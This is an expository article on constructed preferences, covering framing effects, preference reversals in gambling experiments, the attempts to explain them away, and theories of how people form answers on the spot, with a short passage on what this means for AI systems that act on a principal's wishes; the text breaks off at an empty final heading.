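# Constructed preferences, and what it means to consult someone who has no settled answer

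## What it means to ask someone for a preference

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering a question about it, from whatever the question and the moment bring to mind. The idea comes from behavioural decision research, which studies how people actually judge and choose, and has developed there since about 1970. It conflicts with an older assumption in economics and philosophy that people already have preferences and reveal them when they answer questions or make choices. The disagreement matters to anyone whose work involves asking people what they want, such as pollsters and doctors, and now also to designers of AI systems that act on a person's wishes.

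### The standard picture

Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, assumes that a person can rank a set of options, such as three flats to rent. The ranking must meet two conditions, which *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) explains. Completeness requires that, for every pair of flats, the person either prefers one to the other or finds them exactly equal. Transitivity requires that someone who prefers flat a to flat b and b to c also prefers a to c.

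Completeness is a stronger requirement than it seems. If a person with a complete ranking is indifferent between two flats, taking one pound off the rent of either must make them prefer that one. For the same reason, they must have an exact cut-off price for everything they might buy, such that they would rather have the good at a penny less and keep the money at a penny more.

A ranking that meets both conditions can be turned into numbers by giving each flat a score equal to the number of flats on the list, itself included, that it is at least as good as. With no ties, the best of three flats scores 3 and the worst scores 1; tied flats get the same score. These scores form a utility function u, meaning that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when the person finds x at least as good as y. Picking the flat one likes best is then the same as maximising u. *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, a set of lecture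 notes from Columbia University, gives the general theorem: on a finite set of options, a ranking has a utility function if and only if it is a complete preference relation. The "only if" holds because any two numbers can be compared and their order never loops, so a person whose ranking lacks either property has no utility function to maximise. Where outcomes are uncertain, the theory uses expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

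The theory does not explain where a ranking comes from. Following Vilfredo Pareto, economists replaced pleasure with preference as their basic notion, and by the 1930s some of them wanted to remove the remaining psychology from utility. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they still treated preferences as real mental evaluations that guide what people do, not as descriptions that an observer adds afterwards. On that view, the ranking exists before anyone asks about it, and asking is a kind of measurement.

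### Questions that ought to make no difference

Elicitation is any procedure for getting a person to express a preference, such as asking them to make a choice, set a price, give a rating or answer interview questions. Each procedure has a response mode, the form in which the person must answer. Someone comparing two flats might choose one, name the highest rent they would pay for each, or rate both on a scale. In a task called matching, they would fill in a missing value to make the two options equally attractive, such as the rent at which the more distant flat would appeal to them as much as the nearer one.

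A frame is any feature of how a question is worded, arranged or asked that can change without changing the outcomes on offer. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, give as examples the order of candidates on a ballot paper, the option an online shop has ticked in advance, and a casino table on the cover of a holiday catalogue. They exclude any detail that a rational person would take into account, because changing it changes the options themselves. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, used "decision frame" more broadly, for the decision-maker's conception of the problem, which depends partly on the wording and partly on that person's norms and habits. The narrower sense is better suited to studying questions, since an experimenter can change the wording without changing the person's habits.

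If asking someone for a preference measures something that is already there, two principles should hold. In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Slovic treats both as basic to every rational theory of choice. Description invariance requires that a preference stay the same across different descriptions of the same options. Procedure invariance requires that it stay the same across equivalent methods of eliciting it. A settled answer is one that a person holds before the question and would give to any equivalent question.

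Slovic concludes that without this stability nobody can represent a person's preferences as the maximisation of utility. Suppose a person picks x over y under one wording and y over x under another. A utility function assigns each option a single number, and both wordings describe the same options, so the numbers must be the same under both. But the first choice requires u(x) > u(y) and the second requires u(y) > u(x), which cannot both be true. An analyst can still write down a separate utility function for each wording, but has no reason within the theory to call any of the resulting rankings the person's own.

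Wording can change a person's choice without contradicting a utility function if the options are tied. When u(x) = u(y), either choice maximises utility, and the wording may simply break the tie. Salant and Rubinstein write a choice problem as a pair (A, f), where A is the set of options and f is the frame, and ask when one complete and transitive ranking can account for everything that a person picks from A under one frame or another. Sometimes one can. For example, a shopper who takes the first acceptable item on a list will pick different items as the order changes, but a ranking with two tiers, acceptable and not, accounts for all of those choices. This ranking omits any differences among the acceptable items, even though the shopper may like some far more than others. Salant and Rubinstein warn that such a ranking can be very far from what anyone would call the person's underlying preferences.

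### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example of a frame is a story about an epidemic. Students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia read that the US was preparing for an unusual "Asian disease" that would probably kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes to fight it. One group read a version that gave the number of people saved, and another read a version that gave the number who died.

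| Version | Sure programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | "200 people will be saved" (72% chose it) | 1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 probability that no people will be saved (28%) |
| Lives lost (155 students) | "400 people will die" (22% chose it) | 1/3 probability that nobody will die, 2/3 probability that 600 people will die (78%) |

Both rows describe the same pair of programmes, since saving 200 people out of 600 leaves 400 dead. The risky programme also saves 200 people on average. Expected utility theory allows a preference for either programme, but not a preference for the sure one when the text counts survivors and the gamble when it counts deaths. Because different students read each version, no individual gave inconsistent answers. If the two groups were alike, however, at least half of the students would have switched from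 the sure programme to the gamble when the wording changed from survivors to deaths, because the share choosing the sure programme fell by 50 percentage points, from 72 to 22 per cent.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the shift with prospect theory, their account of how people evaluate risks. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and each further unit of gain or loss counts for less than the one before. The wording of the "saved" version suggests 600 deaths as the reference point, so 200 certain survivors look better than a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. The wording of the "die" version suggests no deaths as the reference point, so 400 certain deaths look worse than a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths.

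Because the averages are equal, a person who cares only about the expected number of survivors is exactly indifferent between the programmes and may answer either way, as McKenzie and colleagues point out. A pair of bets from the same 1981 article is harder to explain as a tie. Students made two choices side by side: a sure gain of $240 or a 25 per cent chance of $1,000, and a sure loss of $750 or a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen together by 73 per cent. Together, these give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The opposite combination, which only 3 per cent chose, gives the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, so it is $10 better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 86 other people the two combinations already added up, all 86 took the better one. A version with real payoffs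 produced a similar pattern.

### How well the result has held up

Several critics deny that the two versions of the disease problem are equivalent. If they are right, the experiment changed the content of the question as well as its frame. David Mandel suggested in 2014 that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the sure programme better in the first version than in the second. Under the original wording, 58 per cent of his participants chose the sure programme in the first version and 26 per cent in the second. When he added the word "exactly", the figures were 59 and 43 per cent. His groups had only about 38 people each, and the narrowing of the gap was not statistically significant. In *Exactly* (2013), Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson ran the test with about 98 people per group and still found a strong effect. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn, who uses "exactly"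 when he runs the problem in class, got 63 and 25 per cent from 250 students.

Anton Kühberger objected to a different gap in the wording. The sure programme mentions only the survivors or only the dead, whereas the risky one covers everybody. In 1995 he stated both how many would live and how many would die under the sure programme, and the effect disappeared. McKenzie and colleagues criticise the usual reading of framing effects, but they think such objections have limited force, partly because the same shift occurs with gambles for money, where it is implausible that anyone reads the stated amount as "at least" that much.

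In the largest direct test, *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues ran the problem in 36 samples, 25 of them in the US. They dropped the word "Asian" and named the participants' own country. Among 6,271 people the effect was 0.60 on Cohen's d, a standardised measure of the difference between groups, against 1.13 in the original. With groups of equal size, that corresponds to a gap of at most 29 percentage points, compared with 50 among the 1981 students. The effect was statistically significant in the expected direction in 86 per cent of the samples and in the opposite direction in none. It hardly varied between countries, or between the laboratory and the internet.

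The pandemic let researchers ask about a real disease instead of an imagined one. In *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, Gaines (2025) gave 1,000 Americans a COVID version of the problem in the autumn of 2020, in which lifting all restrictions would lead to 600 deaths a week in the respondent's own state. Responses to the two wordings differed by only about 5 percentage points, which could have been chance. The "saved" version happened to repeat the figure of 600, which made it easier to see that the two wordings were equivalent, but Gaines doubts this explains the result. He also compared his estimate with 11 others from the same year. None was as large as the 1981 effect, but most were at least as large as the one Klein and colleagues had found. Naming COVID rather than an unspecified disease made little difference.

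Fewer studies have followed the same people through both versions. In an unpublished experiment that McKenzie and colleagues describe, 71 per cent chose the sure programme when the text counted lives saved and 55 per cent when it counted deaths, and about 20 per cent switched. Those figures cover only the 53 per cent of participants who passed a hard comprehension question, and people who see both versions in a row may notice the likeness and answer consistently. Even so, 20 per cent is far below the half that the 1981 figures imply. On this evidence, wording changes the answers of a sizeable minority on this problem, and most people would give the same answer either way.

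### Is there an answer to find?

Slovic opens his article with a story that Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler told in 1990 about three baseball umpires. One says he calls pitches as he sees them, like a person who reports an existing value as best they can, perhaps with some bias. Another says he calls them as they are, like a person who knows their values as directly as they know the multiplication table. The last says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." He represents the view that people construct their preferences as they answer.

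Slovic sides with the last umpire, largely because of preference reversals, in which a person chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the one they turned down. The disease problem alone does not settle the question. Someone may hold a firm view about risking lives but report it badly because the word "die" is frightening, as the umpire who calls them as he sees them would expect.

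For AI systems, the issue arises with the principal, the person or body on whose behalf a system acts. The principal might be a patient who has an AI assistant look into treatments, or a company whose AI purchasing agent deals with suppliers. The usual advice for a system that is unsure what its principal wants is to ask. This is good advice if the principal has a settled answer, because a clumsy question may get that answer wrong, but a better question will get closer to it.

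Now suppose that the patient has no settled answer. In the experiments that McKenzie and colleagues review, people rate a treatment more highly when they read that 85 per cent of patients survive than when they read that 15 per cent die. The assistant has to state the figure as survival or as death, and if it gives both, it has to put one first. A patient who had no view will form one partly from what the assistant has just told her. If the assistant rephrases the question to check, it may get a different reply, and she had no earlier preference that would make either reply correct. Some researchers have responded by proposing a "building code", a set of rules for constructing preferences soundly when people can't simply uncover them. An AI system in the assistant's position needs to know what a reply entitles it to do when the principal had no answer until the system asked.

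## The case that preferences are built by the question

The main evidence for the constructive view comes from preference reversals, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on another. Unlike in the disease problem, the same person usually gives both answers, and the options are described the same way both times. Only the response mode changes, so these experiments test procedure invariance.

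The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic looked for reversals because of a pattern they had found in 1968. When people chose between gambles or rated how attractive a gamble was, their answers depended most on the chances of winning and losing, but when they named prices, their answers depended most on the sums of money. Slovic later explained that it should therefore be possible to design two gambles such that a person would choose one but put a higher price on the other.

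### Two bets in a Las Vegas casino

Lichtenstein and Slovic first produced preference reversals among students, then repeated the experiment at the Four Queens Casino. They reported the casino study in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972). A typical pair of bets consisted of a "P bet", with a high probability of a modest win, and a "$ bet", with a low probability of a large one.

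| Bet | Possible win | Possible loss | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 11/12 chance of 12 chips | 1/12 chance of 24 chips | 9 chips |
| $ bet | 2/12 chance of 79 chips | 10/12 chance of 5 chips | 9 chips |

A bet's expected value is its average result per play over many plays. For the P bet it is 11/12 × 12 − 1/12 × 24, or 11 − 2 = 9 chips. For the $ bet it is 2/12 × 79 − 10/12 × 5, or about 13.17 − 4.17, which is also 9 chips. A chip was worth 25 cents, so each bet paid $2.25 on average.

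Participants first chose which of two bets they would rather play, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but they priced the $ bet higher about 88 per cent of the time overall, and 87 per cent of the time when they had chosen the P bet. Knowing which bet someone had chosen was therefore almost no help in predicting which one they would price higher. If both answers came from one ranking in the person's head, the choice should have predicted the prices very well.

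### Could ties or careless answers explain it?

As with the disease problem, the averages are equal, so people may simply have been indifferent. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) had already reported three experiments with students that count against this.

In the largest experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose between imaginary bets in pairs. One pair set a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 (the P bet) against a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 (the $ bet), with small losses otherwise. After each choice, the students marked how strongly they preferred their chosen bet, from 1 for "slight" to 4 for "very strong". After about an hour of other work, they named a selling price for each bet. Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the $ bet every time they had chosen the P bet, reversing their preference. Students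 had rated the P-bet choices they later reversed well above "slight", at an average of 3.10, against 3.06 for those that the prices confirmed.

The third experiment had only 14 students, but Lichtenstein and Slovic designed it to make them as careful as possible. The students played the bets for real winnings. To encourage honest prices, the experimenter used a roulette wheel to generate a counter-offer for each bet. If the counter-offer was at least as high as the student's price, the experimenter bought the bet for the counter-offer amount. Otherwise the student played the bet.

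Under this rule a student does best to name exactly what the bet is worth to him. Suppose it is worth 9 points. If he asks for 12 and the counter-offer is 10, he keeps a bet worth 9 when he could have had 10 points. If he asks for 6 and the counter-offer is 7, he sells a bet worth 9 for 7. The experimenter explained this reasoning, ran up to 12 practice rounds, and asked for every choice and every price three times, reminding the student of his earlier answers before the third. Six of the 14 students still reversed at every opportunity, and five more did so some of the time.

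Lichtenstein and Slovic also asked whether random error could produce the results. They assumed that each person has one true ranking of the two bets but sometimes reports the opposite by accident, at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Let p be the probability that a person truly prefers the P bet. The shares of students who gave each of the four combinations of answers determine the value of p(1 − p), which cannot exceed 0.25. The three experiments gave values between 0.27 and 0.32, so no value of p fits them exactly.

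The nearest possible value is p = 1/2. In that case the two kinds of reversal should be equally common, whatever the rates of error. They were far from equal:

| Experiment | Chose the P bet, priced the $ bet higher | Chose the $ bet, priced the P bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| I: selling prices, imaginary bets | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| II: buying prices, imaginary bets | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| III: selling prices, real bets | 32.1% | 4.8% |

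This test assumes that people make mistakes equally often whichever bet they truly prefer. If people find a $ bet harder to price and, when they make mistakes, mostly price it too high, error could produce more reversals in one direction than in the other. The test does rule out carelessness that is as likely to favour one bet as the other.

In the second experiment, students named the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would sell it for, and they reversed less often. Expected utility theory would predict the opposite. It can allow some reversals with buying prices, because paying for a bet lowers the net payoff from every outcome, but it allows none with selling prices.

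### The money pump

A person with reversed preferences may be open to a money pump, a series of trades that drains their money although they agree to each one. Suppose a player would rather play the P bet than the $ bet, but says the P bet is worth 8 chips to her and the $ bet 14. An experimenter who owns both bets can sell her the $ bet for 14 chips, swap it for the P bet, which she prefers, and then buy the P bet from her for 8 chips. She now holds neither bet and has lost 6 chips. If she still gives the same answers, the experimenter can repeat the trades.

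Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students who had reversed in the third experiment and pressed them to make their answers consistent. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three changed only after hearing how the money pump worked. The other two refused to change anything and said their original answers showed how they really felt.

The nine who gave way may have recognised a mistake and returned to a preference they had held all along, or they may have formed a new one to satisfy an insistent interviewer. The interviews don't show which. The students' descriptions of how they had answered are more informative. One said he had considered the odds when choosing, but had looked at the "relative point value" when setting a price. Another had picked the bet that was surer to earn him points, and found that his view of the $ bet changed when he saw it alone,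 because "it wasn't being compared with something".

The pump's weak point is its first trade, where the player has to buy the $ bet at the price she said she would sell it for. Lichtenstein and Slovic knew that people ask more for a bet when selling than they will pay when buying. If the player would pay only 7 chips for the $ bet, the pump fails. Still, the theory they were testing requires a person to have one value for a bet. Slovic also reports that some people kept to their reversed pattern and handed over money, and that in 1985 Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien pumped participants in their own experiment using a trading procedure.

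Lichtenstein and Slovic did not call the students irrational. Setting a price by starting from the amount to win and adjusting it roughly may save a good deal of effort and usually do little harm, since few situations are set up to exploit the shortcut. Defending the students' habits this way means abandoning the idea that their prices reveal a ranking.

### Economists try to make it disappear

David Grether and Charles Plott brought the effect into economics with *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). They saw that, if the effect was real, people might not be maximising anything even in very simple choices, so they ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics" (quoted by Slovic). They began by listing 13 criticisms and possible flaws, any of which would have made the effect irrelevant to economic theory.

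Their design dealt with several objections. They offered special incentives, in case participants had not been trying. They controlled for the order of the tasks and for income effects, since someone who has already won money may take more risks with the next bet. They let people say they were indifferent, so that a tie would not show up as a preference. They checked whether people were bargaining out of habit, like a seller who opens with a high price. They had economists run the study, because one criticism was that participants might behave oddly for psychologists.

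Reversals remained common, which surprised Grether and Plott. This is stronger evidence than another success by the original team would have been, because the experimenters had hoped for the opposite result and had chosen the controls themselves.

Other economists then tried stronger versions. In 1982 Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel raised the face value of the payoffs and gave the bets in a pair different expected values, so that choosing the worse bet would lower a participant's expected winnings. They still found many reversals. In the same year Reilly put the money on a desk in front of the participants and increased the possible losses. His reversal rate was somewhat lower than Grether and Plott's, but he conceded that the effect persisted. Reversals did eventually disappear in some experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

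### What a reversal implies

A genuine preference reversal violates transitivity, procedure invariance, or both. Either the person's preferences are circular, or their answers depend on how they are asked, or both are true. To prove this, write P for the P bet and D for the $ bet, and write C(P) and C(D) for the cash prices that the person puts on them.

1. The person chooses the P bet over the $ bet, so she prefers P to D.
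2. She puts the higher price on the $ bet, so C(D) is a larger sum than C(P). Since more money is better, she prefers C(D) to C(P).
3. Suppose procedure invariance holds. Then her price for a bet is the sum that she would find exactly as good as the bet if someone offered her a choice between them. She is therefore indifferent between P and C(P), and between D and C(D).
4. Put these together. C(P) is as good as P, P is better than D, and D is as good as C(D). If her preferences are transitive, C(P) is better than C(D).

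The last step contradicts the second, in which she preferred C(D). We must therefore either give up procedure invariance, which the third step assumes, or give up transitivity and accept that her preferences are circular.

The difference matters for the constructive view because a person with circular preferences could still have held them before anyone asked. She would have a definite answer to each comparison, and every method of asking might elicit it, even though no utility function could represent all her answers together. Some economists accepted this possibility and gave up transitivity, as Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden did in regret theory and Peter Fishburn did in a theory of his own. If procedure invariance fails, however, the method of asking affects which bet ranks higher.

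### Telling the two explanations apart

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, found a way to separate the explanations by adding a sum of cash to the choices. Take a participant who has chosen the P bet over the $ bet but priced the P bet at 8 and the $ bet at 14. Now offer her a sum between the two prices, say 10, and ask her to choose between the cash and each bet in turn. If choosing and pricing agree, she should take the 10 rather than the P bet, and the $ bet rather than the 10. Every possible pair of replies has its own diagnosis:

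| Cash or P bet? | Cash or $ bet? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $ bet | Intransitive: her choices match her prices but form a circle |
| Cash | Cash | She overpriced the $ bet |
| P bet | $ bet | She underpriced the P bet |
| P bet | Cash | She overpriced the $ bet and underpriced the P bet |

In the first row, she prefers the P bet to the $ bet, the $ bet to the cash, and the cash to the P bet. In each of the other rows, at least one of her prices conflicts with her choice between that bet and the money. In the second row, for example, she said the $ bet was worth 14 but takes 10 instead of the bet.

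The experiment produced the usual rate of reversals, between 40 and 50 per cent. Only 10 per cent of the reversals were intransitive, and the other 90 per cent violated procedure invariance. In nearly two-thirds of all reversals, people overpriced only the $ bet. In about a quarter, they underpriced the P bet, sometimes while also overpricing the $ bet. Bostic, Herrnstein and Luce came to similar conclusions in 1990 with a somewhat different method.

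This is strong evidence against theories that explain reversals by giving up transitivity, including regret theory. Tversky and his co-authors also rejected explanations that give up independence or the reduction axiom, two other assumptions of expected utility theory. Independence requires that mixing each of two gambles with the same third gamble leave the preference between them unchanged. The reduction axiom requires people to treat a gamble in several stages like a single gamble with the same overall probabilities.

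Slovic uses "overpricing" to mean only that the price a person puts on a bet is higher than the sums they would choose over it. The term doesn't imply that the choice shows the person's true preference and the price is a mistake, or settle which response is right. To support the constructive view, researchers also have to show why pricing and choosing differ, and whether choosing has distortions of its own.

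### Why prices favour the big prize

An early explanation was that people seem to set a price by starting with the amount to win and adjusting it downwards for the chance of not winning, but not by enough. For a P bet such as a 99 per cent chance of winning $4, the starting point is already about right, and a price much above $3.95 is unlikely. For a $ bet such as a 33 per cent chance of winning $16, the starting point is far too high. In the first student experiment, selling prices for $ bets averaged $3.56 above their expected values, which were mostly below $3, while prices for P bets averaged 7 cents below theirs.

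In 1990, Slovic, Dale Griffin and Tversky generalized this into the principle of scale compatibility, which holds that an attribute of an option carries more weight in an answer when it is on the same scale as the answer. A price is in dollars, so the dollar prize has more influence on a price than on a choice. They gave two reasons. Converting a probability into dollars takes extra mental work, which introduces error and may reduce the effect of the probability. The form of the answer also directs attention to whatever matches it. Similarly, people respond faster and more accurately to a control panel when the layout of its controls matches that of its display.

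If compatibility explains reversals, they should become less common when the prize is not money. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky gave participants six pairs of bets, three with cash prizes and three with prizes such as a week's pass to all the cinemas in town or dinner for two at a good restaurant. The rate of reversals fell from 41 per cent for cash to 24 per cent for the other prizes. Compatibility therefore explains a good part of the effect in this experiment, but not all of it.

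Schkade and Johnson (1989) used a computer program to record how long people spent looking at each piece of information. When participants produced reversals, they had spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs while pricing than while choosing, but there was little difference when they produced no reversals. This links the reversals to a difference in attention, though it can't show by itself that attention caused the prices.

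One result from 1971 fits compatibility less well. In the second student experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, the ratio between the two possible wins predicted which bet people would price higher but not which they would choose, as compatibility predicts. But the difference between the possible losses, which were also in dollars, affected choices and not prices. The older idea, that people fix on the amount to win, fits this result better than a rule that gives every sum of money more weight in a price.

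Compatibility should also produce reversals between options that involve no risk. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested this with pairs of delayed payments, such as $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years. Participants chose between the payments in each pair, and also stated the smallest immediate payment they would accept in exchange for each. They chose the earlier payment 74 per cent of the time, but priced the later one higher 75 per cent of the time. More than half of the responses were reversals, mainly because people overpriced the later payment. Attitudes to risk cannot explain these reversals, since both payments were certain.

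### Why choices favour the most important attribute

Slovic's earlier work had already given a reason to doubt that choices are neutral. This matters because a defender of existing preferences could accept everything so far and say that choices reveal what people want, while prices are a poor way of asking. In a study Slovic published in 1975, people first adjusted pairs of options, such as typists who differed in speed and accuracy, until the two were equally attractive. In a later session, the same people chose between the options they had made equal. If the matching had found a real tie, the choices should have split evenly. Instead, people tended to choose whichever option was better on the more important attribute, such as the more accurate typist.

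Tversky, Sattath and Slovic built a theory of response modes on this finding in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988). They compared choosing to putting two objects on opposite sides of a balance to find the heavier one, and matching to weighing each object on a scale with a sliding weight. The two weighing methods always agree about which object is heavier. According to their prominence hypothesis, however, choosing and matching disagree in a predictable direction, because the more important attribute gets more weight in choosing than in matching.

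They tested it with a problem about road deaths in Israel, where about 600 people died in traffic accidents each year. The ministry of transportation was considering two safety programmes:

| Programme | Expected casualties a year | Yearly cost | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 500 | $55 million | 67% |
| Y | 570 | $12 million | 33% |

Other groups saw the same table with one of the four numbers missing and filled it in so that the two programmes became equally attractive. Tversky and his colleagues used the answers to work out which programme each person would prefer with the original numbers. For example, someone who wrote $40 million for the cost of X finds the two programmes equally good at that cost, so they must prefer Y when X costs $55 million. By this measure, only 4 per cent favoured X.

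Compared with Y, programme X saves 70 more people a year and costs $43 million more, or about $614,000 for each additional life. Two-thirds of those who chose between the programmes were apparently willing to pay that much. Nearly everybody who did the matching task gave a lower figure. The person in the example would pay $28 million for the 70 lives, or $400,000 each. Different people did the two tasks, but if the groups were alike, at least 63 per cent of people would rank the programmes differently depending on the task.

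Tversky, Sattath and Slovic suggested that the two tasks lead people to reason in different ways. When choosing, people can take the option that is better on the attribute they consider most important. This is easier than working out how much money a life is worth, and easier to justify, since "it saves more lives" is a good reason. They can't do this when matching, because filling in a missing cost requires deciding how much money to trade for lives. Their models therefore let the rate at which a person trades one attribute against another depend on the kind of answer required.

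On this account, the Las Vegas reversals are one instance of a wider gap between choosing and matching. Setting a price for a bet is a form of matching, because it means finding a sum as good as the bet. The chance of winning is the prominent attribute, so it counts for more in a choice than in a price. Compatibility and prominence can both contribute to the same reversal, since compatibility gives the prize more weight in the price and prominence gives the odds more weight in the choice.

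So choice cannot easily be defended as the method that reveals real preferences. The experiments do not favour the arguments for either choice or matching. Someone could defend choice as more natural, or as what people do in shops, while someone else could prefer matching because it makes people face the trade-off between lives and money that a choice lets them avoid. In a report on his research, Tversky called the dependence of choice on the method of elicitation perhaps the main observation that calls for a constructive approach.

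### What Slovic concludes, and about which decisions

By 1995, Slovic thought that research on reversals and related effects had undermined the idea that people have a complete ranking of all the options and pick the top one. He wrote that people construct their preferences on the spot rather than reading them off a "master list", and that the result depends on factors such as the response mode, the framing, time pressure and the complexity of the task. He cited the psychologist David Krantz, who suggested in 1991 that people have many goals with no common measure and that there may be nothing for them to maximise. If Krantz is right, a person who chose programme X but whose matching answer implied a preference for Y has no hidden ranking that would show which answer was mistaken.

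This conclusion goes further than the experiments require. They show that none of these methods can be assumed free of influence from the form of the answer, but people may still have had preferences to measure, just as a room still has a temperature when two faulty thermometers disagree. Slovic argues that construction explains the pattern of disagreement well. The pull of the prize on prices and of the prominent attribute on choices follows from how people work out an answer, whereas a theory of existing preferences would need an added account of biased reporting to predict the same thing.

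He also limits the claim to options that are "important, complex, and perhaps unfamiliar". His examples include gambles, jobs, homes, surgical treatments and the environment, where economists had been asking people how much they would pay for cleaner air. The bets that supplied most of the evidence were unfamiliar, but they were simple and, at a few dollars each, unimportant. The road safety problem fits his description better, although nobody who answered it had to pay for either programme. Slovic's claim leaves open the possibility that people have settled answers about ordinary purchases they have made many times.

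## How an answer is put together and why it can then last

Psychologists have proposed several processes by which people might work out a preference while they are answering a question. The proposals differ mainly in whether the question affects the memories that come to mind, the reasons a person can give, or the importance she attaches to each feature of the options. They are compatible, and all of these processes may contribute to a single decision.

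### The order in which memories arrive

Weber and Johnson, in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, start from the idea that people retrieve knowledge about what they like the same way they retrieve any other knowledge. Their account is now called query theory. A query is a question that a person asks her own memory, usually without noticing. She makes these queries one at a time and tends to finish one side before starting the other, so she looks for everything good about an option before anything bad.

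The task determines the order in which a person queries her memory. Someone picking one of three CDs first asks herself what she likes about each of them. A homeowner who has to name a selling price thinks of her house's good points before its drawbacks, and a buyer may do the reverse. The order matters because of interference, a well-established property of memory in which recalling some items makes it harder, for a short time, to recall others that compete with them. In Weber and Johnson's example, someone who has just moved house is about to recall her new phone number when a newspaper's customer service agent reads out the old one, and she can no longer recall the new one. In the same way, answers to the first query make answers to the next harder to recall. The person ends up with more thoughts on the side she considered first, and she prefers whatever the balance of her thoughts favours.

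Columbia Business School's *query theory and aspect listing* uses the example of choosing between a $40 gift card today and a $45 card in a week. One person first thinks of a book she wants to read now, while another first thinks that she needs nothing now and might as well wait for the extra $5. They may choose differently even if both thoughts were available to each of them.

Weber and Johnson cite experiments that Hoch published in 1984 and 1985 as support for query theory, which came later. Hoch asked people to list reasons why they would buy a consumer product in the future and reasons why they would not, and he varied which list came first. Whichever list came first was longer, and people who started with the reasons for buying were more likely to predict that they would buy. When Hoch left a gap between the lists and the prediction, the first list lost its advantage and the second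 counted for more. This result fits query theory well, because interference wears off quickly.

The theory also explains why some considerations hardly enter an answer. People can easily say what a can of Diet Coke costs, but find it hard to name something that costs $2.95. Weber and Johnson suggest that people organise their knowledge by item, with prices attached, and have no mental list of what a given sum would buy. When people in their laboratory set prices for a mug, they readily listed its good and bad points but almost never mentioned what else they could do with the money.

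### Reasons for taking and reasons for leaving

Shafir, Simonson and Tversky argued in 1993 that people decide by finding reasons for one option over another. On this view, a frame affects a choice by making some reasons more prominent than others. People look for merits when asked to choose an option and for faults when asked to reject one.

With only two options, choosing one is the same as rejecting the other, but a person's answer can still depend on which she is asked to do. Suppose one flat has a wonderful view and a damp bedroom, and the other is unremarkable in every way. If she is asked which to take, she looks for merits and could choose the first flat for its view, but if she is asked which to reject, she looks for faults and could reject the same flat for its damp bedroom.

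The Israeli road safety problem fits this account, since most people chose the programme that saved more lives but few favoured it when matching. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec describe another case, from work by Hsee and colleagues. People assessed two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and one who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. They judged the first more favourably when they saw the candidates separately, but preferred the second when they saw the two side by side. A figure of 5,000 jobs is hard to assess alone, whereas anyone can tell that a conviction is bad. Seeing both candidates let people weigh the extra 4,000 jobs against the conviction.

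The theory's weakness is that it is easy to apply after a choice has been made, since almost any choice has some reason in its favour. Weber and Johnson treat it as part of their own account, in which the reasons are what people recall first. They recommend that researchers measure people's reasons and also manipulate them, as Hoch did by changing the order of his lists.

### Weights that move towards the choice

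In most models of choice, a person's view of the features determines her view of the options. Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon proposed in 1999 that the influence also runs the other way, in a process called constraint satisfaction. Suppose someone is choosing between a flat near work and a larger one further out, and leans very slightly towards the near one. The lean makes a short commute seem a little more important and a spare room a little less. The near flat then looks better still, which shifts the importance of the two features further. The loop ends when one flat is far enough ahead for her to choose it with confidence. These changes in how she rates and weighs the features are called coherence shifts.

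Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, used imaginary job offers to measure constructed preferences. They asked 28 students to rate the desirability of various job features from −5 to +5, and to weight the importance of salary, holidays, office and commute from 0 to 8. The students then received two offers. Splendor offered a private office and an 18-minute commute, but paid $600 less than the industry average of $40,000 and gave little holiday. Bonnie's Best paid $800 more than the average and gave more holiday, but came with a cubicle and a 35-minute commute. After choosing an offer, the students rated and weighted everything again.

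Before the offers arrived, the students gave an average weight of 5.7 to the aspects on which the job they later chose was worse. By the time they decided, this weight had fallen to 4.57. The weight of the aspects on which that job was better rose only from 5.7 to 5.9, which could have been chance. Simon and colleagues also combined the students' desirability ratings into a score for how strongly those ratings favoured the chosen job. This score rose from 0.41 before the offers to 0.95 at the decision.

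Earlier experiments by the same group found that most of the shift happens before people decide, which is evidence that the students weren't just justifying a choice they had already made. The second questionnaire named the employer, so a student might have rated the cubicle more favorably with the higher salary in mind, but Simon and colleagues doubt that this could have moved all the ratings in the predicted direction.

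The score was already above zero before the students had seen either offer, so they already leaned towards one kind of job. Deciding made the lean stronger. Simon and colleagues therefore describe coherence shifts as an "amplification, or inflation, of existing preferences" and report no case in which a shift reversed a preference. This mechanism explains how a weak preference becomes a confident one, but it doesn't show that people start with no preference.

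### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

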